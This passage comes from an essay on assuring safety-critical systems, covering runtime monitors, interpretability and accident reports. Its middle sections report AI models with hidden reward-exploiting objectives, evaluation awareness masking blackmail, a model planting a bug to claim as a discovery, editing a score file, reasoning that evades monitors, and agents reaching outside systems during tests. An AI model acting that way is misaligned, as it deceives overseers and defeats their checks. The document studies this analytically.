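where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the guarantee for an obstacle half a metre high extends to 30 metres. A car with the dry-road brakes described earlier could stop within that distance from about 16 metres per second (58 km/h), ignoring the interval between checks. For an obstacle 70 centimetres high, the guarantee extends to 50 metres and the limit rises to about 22 metres per second (78 km/h). The safe speed therefore depends on the smallest obstacle that engineers decide to guard against.

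Perception Simplex stops the car whenever the learned system misses an obstacle that looks dangerous. It has no lane information, so it may also stop for something in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues gave the monitor the lane boundaries from the learned system. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

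In a simulator, they made the learned driving system miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times in each position.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided every time | Finished every run |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely every time | Finished 1 run in 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely every time | Finished 7 runs in 10 |

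They also tested communication in the other direction, in a different simulator. The monitor sent the missed obstacle to the planning software, so the planner could look for a way around it before the monitor had to brake. The car finished 29 of 39 runs.

Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from using unverifiable information. Bansal and colleagues argue that their exception to this rule preserves the original guarantee, which covers only failures of obstacle detection. They say a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway, just as it would be if its brakes failed. They don't let the monitor use anything that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could make both fail.

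The exception makes danger more likely when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault alone leads to danger 10 per cent of the time, an uncaught obstacle fault does so 50 per cent of the time, and a lane fault misleads the monitor half the time. By the paper's formulas, the chance of danger when both fail is 10 per cent with Perception Simplex, 32.5 per cent with Synergistic Simplex and 55 per cent with no monitor.

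How much this matters depends on how often the two fail together. Bansal and colleagues treat them as independent because neither output feeds into the other. But in their experiment, one network produced both from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or an unfamiliar street might disturb both. Their tests couldn't show whether this happens, because they ran them in clear daylight without traffic and assumed lane detection was correct. The guarantee also applies only when the sensors work and obstacles don't move towards the car.

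### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors look for signs that the learned model is in a situation it can't handle reliably, rather than for danger in the world. Safety-case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for a British defence laboratory include separate guards for the environment, the component's health and its behaviour. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division and tests it on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

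An *operational design domain monitor* checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the approach path the system was designed for. It can use satellite navigation and motion sensors, so it doesn't need machine learning. An *out-of-distribution monitor* looks for images unlike those in the training data. It measures brightness, colour saturation, visual disorder and the number of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is extreme. An *out-of-model-scope monitor* compares values inside the network with those the network produced when its output was correct.

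The researchers trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. All figures are percentages of the 2,212 test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
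| Operational design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out of distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out of model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught 48 per cent of the network's errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The network was wrong on 18 per cent of the images they accepted, compared with 20 per cent of all images. Only the monitor that used the network's internal values did much better than chance on its own, catching about 20 per cent of the errors while rejecting 11 per cent of the images.

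Dario and colleagues then blurred the images or added fog, noise or extra brightness. With medium defocus blur, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. With medium blur that imitates frosted glass, errors made up 38.6 per cent of the results, and the monitor caught only 6.0 percentage points of them, slightly fewer than if it had rejected the same number of images at random. An image can evidently look ordinary by these four measures and still cause the network to make an error.

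The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so better ones may exist. They conclude that current monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems. Rejecting every image in fog may be the right decision if a pilot or another landing system can take over, but not if the aircraft has no other way to land.

### Finding out where the model is weak

A monitor also makes it safer to collect evidence about the component it contains. Engineers can record how often a learned model is right while it runs behind the monitor or in *shadow mode*, where its decisions don't affect the vehicle. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose keeping a separate record for each situation, such as rain at night. CUBICS doesn't intervene, but it can show engineers where to restrict the model or improve the guard.

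Herd and colleagues applied it to a detector trained on BDD100K, a large set of American driving images. For each situation, they estimated the chance that the detector finds a person who is present:

Estimated chance = (people found + 1) / (people present + 2)

The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting belief, which matters only when there are few data.

| Situation | People found | People present | Estimated chance |
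|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All images together | 16,101 | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 375 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 22 | 25.0% |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog. The estimate for fog is rough because it is based on only 22 people. Changing the starting belief from very pessimistic to very optimistic moves that estimate from 21.7 to 28.3 per cent, but moves the clear-day estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An engineer could reasonably ban the detector from fog at dawn and dusk until somebody collects more data in those conditions.

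In operation, the car may be unsure which situation it is in. If CUBICS puts the chance of clear weather at 80 per cent and of fog at 20 per cent, it adds 0.8 of each result to the clear-weather record and 0.2 to the fog record. Small mistakes about the weather can then distort the estimates for rare situations. By the formula above, if the car wrongly recorded 1 per cent of the clear-day results as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for fog would double to about 51 per cent. Herd and colleagues also found that misplaced results inflate the estimates most where data are scarce. Engineers therefore need good evidence for the weather classifier too, and for any other component that chooses between guards for different conditions.

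### Language models with checkable outputs

Engineers can contain a language model in a similar way if a separate program can check its output. Suppose a hospital asks a model to write a staff rota. A short conventional program can check that every shift has enough nurses and that nobody works too many hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it then doesn't matter how the model arrived at the rota. They apply the same reasoning to plans, program code and physical designs that engineers can test with established analysis tools or simulators.

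A model can also use the checker's results to improve its work. In *autoformalization*, it translates a written requirement into a formal language that a verification tool can analyse. If the tool finds a problem, the model receives the error report or counterexample and tries again. The tool can show that the formal version is consistent or has some required property, but someone still has to confirm that the formal version means the same as the original text.

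The checker's mistakes matter more when the model is bad at the task. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until an answer passes. If 10 per cent of the model's attempts are wrong, about one accepted answer in 900 is wrong. If 90 per cent are wrong, about one accepted answer in 12 is wrong. Engineers therefore can't judge how reliable the accepted answers are from the checker's error rate alone.

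Checkers also have limits. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a simulator built for ordinary aircraft may not work for a design whose left and right sides differ. For some tasks, such as advising on strategy, no reliable analysis tool exists, and the only automatic check may be another learned model.

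## Looking inside the component

When engineers cannot reliably check a component's output, they may still be able to examine the component itself. Some suppliers of off-the-shelf software will provide the source code for a fee. Reading the code is slow, though, and the design documents describe the same product in far fewer pages.

### Design documents that would have misled

*Software Criticality Analysis of COTS/SOUP* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2002) describes an assessment of off-the-shelf software for a safety-related system. The team ranked the software's components by importance to safety and checked that the less important ones could not interfere with the rest. Assessors who can show this can spend most of their effort on the more important components. The team used a *Hazop*, a structured review of what would happen if each function in a design gave no output, or a late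 or wrong one. They worked from the design documents and a detailed analysis of about 100,000 lines of code. The analysis showed that using the documents alone would have given misleading results.

Suppose the documents for a controller show the display software and the shutdown logic as separate boxes, but in the code both write to the same block of memory. A fault in the display software could then change the temperature at which the plant shuts down. An assessor who had only the documents would class the display software as harmless and hardly look at it.

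The example suggests that assessors should claim less when a supplier lets them see only the documents, though one product isn't enough to tell how often documents mislead. Full inspection is slow. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need about six months of full-time work to read 100,000 lines of code once.

### The compiler that hid its own changes

Source code can mislead too. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a program can do something that appears in no source code. His example was the Unix C compiler, which was itself written in C.

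Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" first describes a harmless change to a compiler. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognize \v as the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They put the number 11 in the compiler's source code and compile it. The new compiler translates \v as 11, so they can replace the 11 in the source with \v and compile again. The number no longer appears in the source, but each version of the compiler passes it on to the next.

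Thompson used the same mechanism for an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. The altered compiler would still insert them into any new compiler it built from the clean source.

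Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from tools they can't trust. He added that an attacker could also hide a malicious change in other tools, or in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a practical way to detect the attack. The engineer needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler that they trust:

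1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the trusted compiler. The result will differ from the suspect compiler byte for byte, because the two compilers generate different machine code, but it should translate programs as the source prescribes.
2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and was built from that source by an earlier copy of itself, steps 1 and 2 repeat that build with an equivalent compiler, so the files should match. If it contains Thompson's changes, the second file will lack them and the files will differ. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, such as a date that the compiler writes into its output.

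Separately written programs often share mistakes, but two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same hidden changes by accident, so an attacker would have to tamper with both. A match shows only that the source code accurately represents the program that runs, so someone still has to read the source and decide whether it is safe.

### Every weight is visible

A learned model has no source code in this sense, but anyone who has the file can read every one of its weights.

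Reading 100 billion weights at one per second would take more than 3,000 years. Reading them faster would not help much, because a single weight has no meaning of its own. In machine code, each instruction has a defined effect, so a patient expert could in principle find Thompson's password by examining the compiled login program. In a neural network, a concept such as "spider" usually corresponds to a pattern across many numbers, each of which is also part of the patterns for other concepts.

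*Interpretability* research tries to find these patterns, which researchers call *features*. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text it has read as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, meaning a set of proportions between the numbers. The model might not use a direction that correlates with a concept, so researchers change the feature while the model runs and check whether the output changes as expected.

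Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Apart from a rescaling step, it calculates:

word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activation at a middle layer. J describes how a small change in h affects the model's last layer, averaged over 1,000 sample texts. W is the model's own table for turning the last layer into a score for each word.

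One test sentence was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it ranked high in the lens at the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated this with 50 questions that each depended on an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An unrelated change would hardly ever produce that answer, so the results are good evidence that the lens often finds something the model uses. But the swap failed in at least 30 per cent of trials on every model, even though the researchers had chosen simple factual questions for the test.

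### What the lens adds to tests

An inspection method is most useful when it reveals something that tests miss. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model that other researchers had given a hidden objective. The model tended to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the start of the model's answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared there for a comparison model without the objective.

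This resembles finding Thompson's changes without waiting for somebody to type the secret password. But the researchers knew what the objective was, so they knew which words to count. An auditor who doesn't know the objective has to pick out suspicious words from 25-word lists at many layers and positions, and most of those lists contain ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

The lens can also show that a model did well on a test for a bad reason. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 handled email for an invented company and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. If the runs were independent, this result would put the blackmail rate below about 1.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which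 the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent.

The experiment shows that recognising the test was one cause of the clean record. But the 7 per cent is not an estimate of what the model would do in a real company, because removing those directions may have disturbed its reasoning in other ways. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

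#### When the lens finds nothing

Finding nothing suspicious with the lens is much weaker evidence than finding something suspicious. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activation. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently has other ways to use the same information, and the researchers accept that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the lens. The lens works with single words or word fragments, so it can also miss a concept that has no short name.

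Developers can also change what the lens shows. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write thoughtful reflections on honesty whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. On one later test, which had no such interruptions, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens. When the researchers removed 176 related directions, the score rose to 0.22, so those directions accounted for most of the improvement. But if developers trained a model to produce reassuring reflections without checking its conduct, the same words might appear in the lens and be much weaker evidence of honest behavior.

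#### Use in release decisions

Anthropic's researchers have applied the lens to cases from the release of Opus 4.6. During the pre-release audit, the model failed to find a bug in some operating system code, decided to insert one and planned to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its text contained any word suggesting deception. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation". Gurnee and colleagues present these cases to illustrate what the lens can reveal, not as reasons for or against releasing the model. In both cases, an auditor could also have found the problem by reading what the model did.

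### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It is much easier to inspect than an activation because it is mostly in ordinary language, but it can be an inaccurate description of how the model reached its answer.

There is reason to take a model's written reasoning seriously when a task is hard, because if the model can't solve a problem without writing, the writing has to contain something relevant to the solution. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest lens directions in Sonnet 4.5 and gave it mathematics problems. Its score fell much less when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly. This suggests that the written steps replaced some of the computation the model would otherwise have done internally.

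That condition has become less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the written reasoning. Astra can do many more tasks than its predecessors without writing reasoning, and it tends to write less. In some tests on health questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. However, its final answers acknowledged such influences more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

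OpenAI also measured how well models can follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as writing only in lower case. A high score is a bad sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning at will could also make it misleading. These are the results for reasoning of about the same length, between 750 and 1,250 words or word fragments:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
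|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the models had to identify an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. The two older models still wrote down a likely name. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer.

The assurance a monitor can give depends on how often a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Suppose that a model misbehaves in one run out of 100, and that its reasoning reveals this 90 per cent of the time. If a monitor finds nothing in the reasoning, the chance that the model misbehaved in that run drops to about one in 1,000. If the reasoning reveals only 40 per cent of misbehaviour, the chance is still about one in 170. The monitor reports the same clean result in both cases, so engineers have to measure how often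 the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, and repeat the measurement for each new model.

#### Why OpenAI released the model anyway

OpenAI says it was confident enough to release Astra because, in its evaluations, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. The company also monitors Astra's actions, which are often enough to reveal severe misbehaviour without the model's reasoning. In effect, OpenAI relied more on tests because inspection had become less informative.

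Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of the model. In 41 and 51 per cent of samples at the two highest effort settings, the model's reasoning contained references to being evaluated. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

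OpenAI has not fully explained the decline. It is fairly confident that it did not cause the decline by directly rewarding or penalising what the model wrote in its reasoning, and "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the greater control. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped transformers. These pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more work before writing anything. Outside experts fear that other companies will take this further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

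Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning. The company is investigating monitors that read activations, and using them would make the reliability of tools like the Jacobian lens much more important.

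### Does anyone need to know how it works?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that the lack of understanding of how AI systems work is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Buyers of compilers and controllers often can't explain how those products work either, but the designers usually can. His concern matters most for systems such as aircraft, which need failure rates so low that, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue, tests can't replace an understanding of the design.

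The philosopher Alex London defended the opposite view for medicine in 2019. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, a paper critical of his argument, London noted that doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they work, and that other treatments rested on convincing theories that later turned out to be wrong. He therefore trusts carefully gathered evidence that a treatment works more than an explanation of why it should. On this view, a hospital should check whether an opaque model is accurate and not insist on an explanation of how it works.

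Some clinical researchers have drawn the same conclusion about their own models. *OASIS +* describes a model that predicts which hospital patients are likely to die and argues that such models should meet the same standard as medicines. Doctors would see the predictions only for a randomly chosen group of patients. If those patients did better than the rest, hospitals should adopt the model.

This is a sound way to judge a model like that one, because the model resembles a drug in relevant ways. A drug is a fixed substance, and regulators approve it for a stated use, at a stated dose, in patients like those in the trial. If a manufacturer altered the molecule in aspirin, the old trials might not apply to the new version. The hospital model takes ten measurements and gives one prediction, and its developers can leave it unchanged after the trial.

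Even a narrow model can fail outside the conditions in which it was tested. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of reasoning from mechanisms in medicine, warns that a model trained on one population may fail badly in another, and that nobody may notice until it has harmed patients. Doctors face a similar problem when they give a drug to patients who were excluded from its trial. But they often know something about how the body absorbs the drug or which organs it affects, so they have some idea what to watch for. Without any account of how a model works, a hospital has little choice but to test it again on its own patients.

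Trials also suit medicine because its safety targets are less strict than aviation's. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, doctors can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. That risk may be acceptable for a drug that treats a serious illness, especially if the doctor can stop the treatment. Doctors can also protect patients by monitoring them during treatment. For example, they regularly test the blood of patients on lithium, because an effective dose is only slightly lower than a toxic one.

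A general-purpose language model fits the analogy badly. It has no single stated use, its developers replace it often, and users can combine it with tools that no trial included. Unlike aspirin, it may also detect that it is in a trial. London's argument can justify using a particular version of the model for a particular task after a good trial of that task, but not a general claim that the model is safe.

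*“Just” accuracy?* accepts much of London's account of medicine but objects that fairness requires an explanation when a model helps to decide which patients receive scarce treatment. A patient who is refused a bed in intensive care may want to know why, and no trial can answer that question, however accurate it shows the model to be on average.

Amodei and London therefore disagree less than they seem to, since London's examples are treatments with a defined purpose and Amodei is concerned about much more general systems. Engineers can do without an explanation if tests can cover the intended use at the required failure rate. Otherwise, they need some reason to expect the component to behave the same way in situations they haven't tested. The design of conventional software often provides that reason, but interpretability has so far provided only parts of one for large learned models, such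 as a feature that explains why a model passed a particular test.

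## What accident reports show

Engineers who use a component in a situation they haven't tested need a reason to expect it to work there. When that reason turns out to be wrong and an accident follows, investigators often discover what it was.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history from lawsuits and government files.

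The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Their hardware could work safely without a computer, which only added convenience. The Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks that blocked unsafe settings. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the old software but left out some of the hardware protection, which made safety depend much more on the software.

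AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. The only computer failures it considered were those caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances. It assigned "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

One of the programming errors in the Therac-25 appeared only when an operator acted within a short interval, so the machines could run for thousands of hours before it appeared. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 had the same error, but its interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was hurt. The Therac-20's good record was evidence that the software and the interlocks were safe together, but AECL kept only the software for the Therac-25.

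After the second overdose, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It claimed its repair had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed. The beam was too intense for the machine's instruments to measure, and they indicated a low dose, so operators had no independent warning.

In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration asked AECL to tell its customers to stop routine treatment. AECL then added a circuit that cuts off the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong, and an interlock on the turntable that positions equipment in the beam. An official at the agency, quoted by Leveson and Turner, was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences, but would not say that every dangerous software error was gone. Three decades later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*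 that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Ariane 5 and the faster rocket

The first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), describes the rocket's guidance unit as practically the same as the one on Ariane 4. The Board presumed that the engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

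The Ariane 5 failure began in a routine that aligned the guidance unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in its last seconds. The extra running time had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, and the routine served no purpose after lift-off.

The routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail. They left three of them unprotected to limit the load on the processor, and because they believed those three would stay well within range. The speed value stayed in range on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

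When the value became too large, the guidance unit shut down, as its specification required. The designers had random hardware faults in mind when they set that requirement, but the identical backup had already shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then processed diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened.

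Engineers could have checked the assumption beforehand with a ground test using simulated signals, which would have exposed the problem. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The project had also planned to include the real unit in simulations of the whole flight, but decided in 1992 to use a software imitation instead. The Board accepted the technical reasons for this but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. The engineers would have had to show that conditions on the two rockets were sufficiently alike before calling the unit proven in use.

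The Board made 14 recommendations. It wanted engineers to switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, test with realistic trajectories, and have sensors keep sending their best estimate instead of shutting down. It also wanted them to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the changes could cost up to $320 million.

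### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. It acted when a sensor showed a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a sensor on one side gave readings that were far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

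KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, lists nine contributing factors. One was that MCAS relied on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and classed the hazard as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that decision in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The classification depended on pilots recognising the movement and promptly correcting it. Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

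Boeing tested an MCAS malfunction in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. In the accident flights, the sensor's wrong readings also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The airline crews therefore faced several problems at once instead of the single clear one the test pilots had faced.

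Three crews faced this failure. The Lion Air crew on the flight before the first crash eventually switched off the electric trim, which moves the tail surface, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew evidently used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the flight data suggest that someone later switched the trim back on. None of the three crews behaved as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had in effect relied on pilots as a component of its safety argument, but had not tested how they would respond in the conditions they would face.

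Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too high. The NTSB made seven recommendations, some of which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) lists. The board asked for better ways to validate assumptions about pilots and for similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft.

### One update in 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of rules for detecting attacks. Its Falcon software, which reads such files, runs in the innermost part of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

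According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis that August, the company had introduced a type of rule with 21 fields in February, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values. The tests didn't reveal this because they accepted any value in the last field, so the program never had to read one. The company released four sets of these rules in March and April without trouble. The July file contained the first rule to use the 21st field, so the program tried to read a value that wasn't there and crashed. A separate checker had approved the file because it was written as if the program received 21 values.

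Many customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind so that others would discover any problems first, but this setting applied only to the program itself. Everyone received the rule files at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff often had to repair the crashed computers one at a time. The company now checks the number of fields, releases rule files in stages and lets customers delay them.

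A CrowdStrike update caused systems at seemingly unrelated organizations, such as airlines and hospitals, to fail on the same morning. None of them would have found this common cause by examining its own systems unless it had also asked who else could change them.

Failures in a system of systems can also be emergent. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, exclude cases where a component fails and the effects spread, so the CrowdStrike crashes were not emergent in their sense. A better example is the 2019 disruption around London's Victoria and London Bridge stations. No component broke its own rules, but the backup systems didn't engage because the power supply had not failed critically and the disturbance was too small to trigger a response. Finding the problem required comparing the disturbances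 one system might produce with the level at which another would react.

### Two accidents with self-driving cars

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times. Each time the classification changed, the software started predicting her path from scratch. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was unavoidable but did not brake, because Uber had suppressed emergency braking to keep the car from reacting to false alarms. Uber assumed that an attentive safety driver would take over, but the driver was looking at her phone. Like Boeing, the company had relied on a person to compensate for the automation's failures without good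 evidence that the person would do so.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with no safety driver. The robotaxi braked but also hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

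The car's perception software, which includes learned models, misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact and lost track of the woman, although her legs were still in a camera's view. The car then pulled over, as Cruise had designed it to do after some collisions. Pulling over is usually sensible because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash, but it depends on the software detecting anyone in the way. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

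California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after certain collisions. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Developers of AI agents also make assumptions about their test conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation that OpenAI had assumed was isolated.

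### Parts that worked until something around them changed

The Ariane guidance unit and MCAS did what their designers had specified. The Therac-25 and CrowdStrike software contained programming errors, but these had been harmless while the Therac-20's interlocks limited the damage from one and no rule used CrowdStrike's 21st field. In each case, a change elsewhere made a tolerable weakness dangerous. A reviewer who asked only whether the component worked would have found plenty of evidence that it did.

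Engineers can look for such changes more easily if the supplier declares the component's limits. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought that this declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. The supplier of a learned model can declare the conditions covered by its training and test data, but may not know the model's limits because nobody chose them. For example, a list of weather and lighting conditions wouldn't have warned Cruise about a person under the car.

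### Must complex systems have accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people manage them. These systems are *complex*, meaning that their parts interact in unfamiliar ways, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that trouble in one part quickly affects others. Perrow thought that nuclear power stations were both. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since the collapse of one department is unlikely to bring down another, while an assembly line is tightly coupled but simple.

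His main example was the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, in which a leak combined with closed backup valves, a hidden warning light and a misleading indicator. Each was the kind of small fault that every large plant has. Suppose a plant has a billion possible combinations of such faults, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 63 per cent (1 − e⁻¹), even though an engineer could reasonably dismiss any particular combination.

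*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary by the German research group RVS, objects that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, which can't cause an accident until some event occurs. This doesn't refute Perrow, who expects such events to keep occurring, but engineers may still be able to prevent some of them.

Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, regards accidents as failures of control. She argues that engineers should identify the conditions that must always hold, then make sure that each one is enforced and that someone would notice if enforcement failed. On the Therac-25, the beam must not fire unless the turntable was in position. Only software enforced this condition, and when the software failed, the dose readings were falsely reassuring. Leveson accepts that "there is always another software bug", but denies that a bug has to injure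 anyone.

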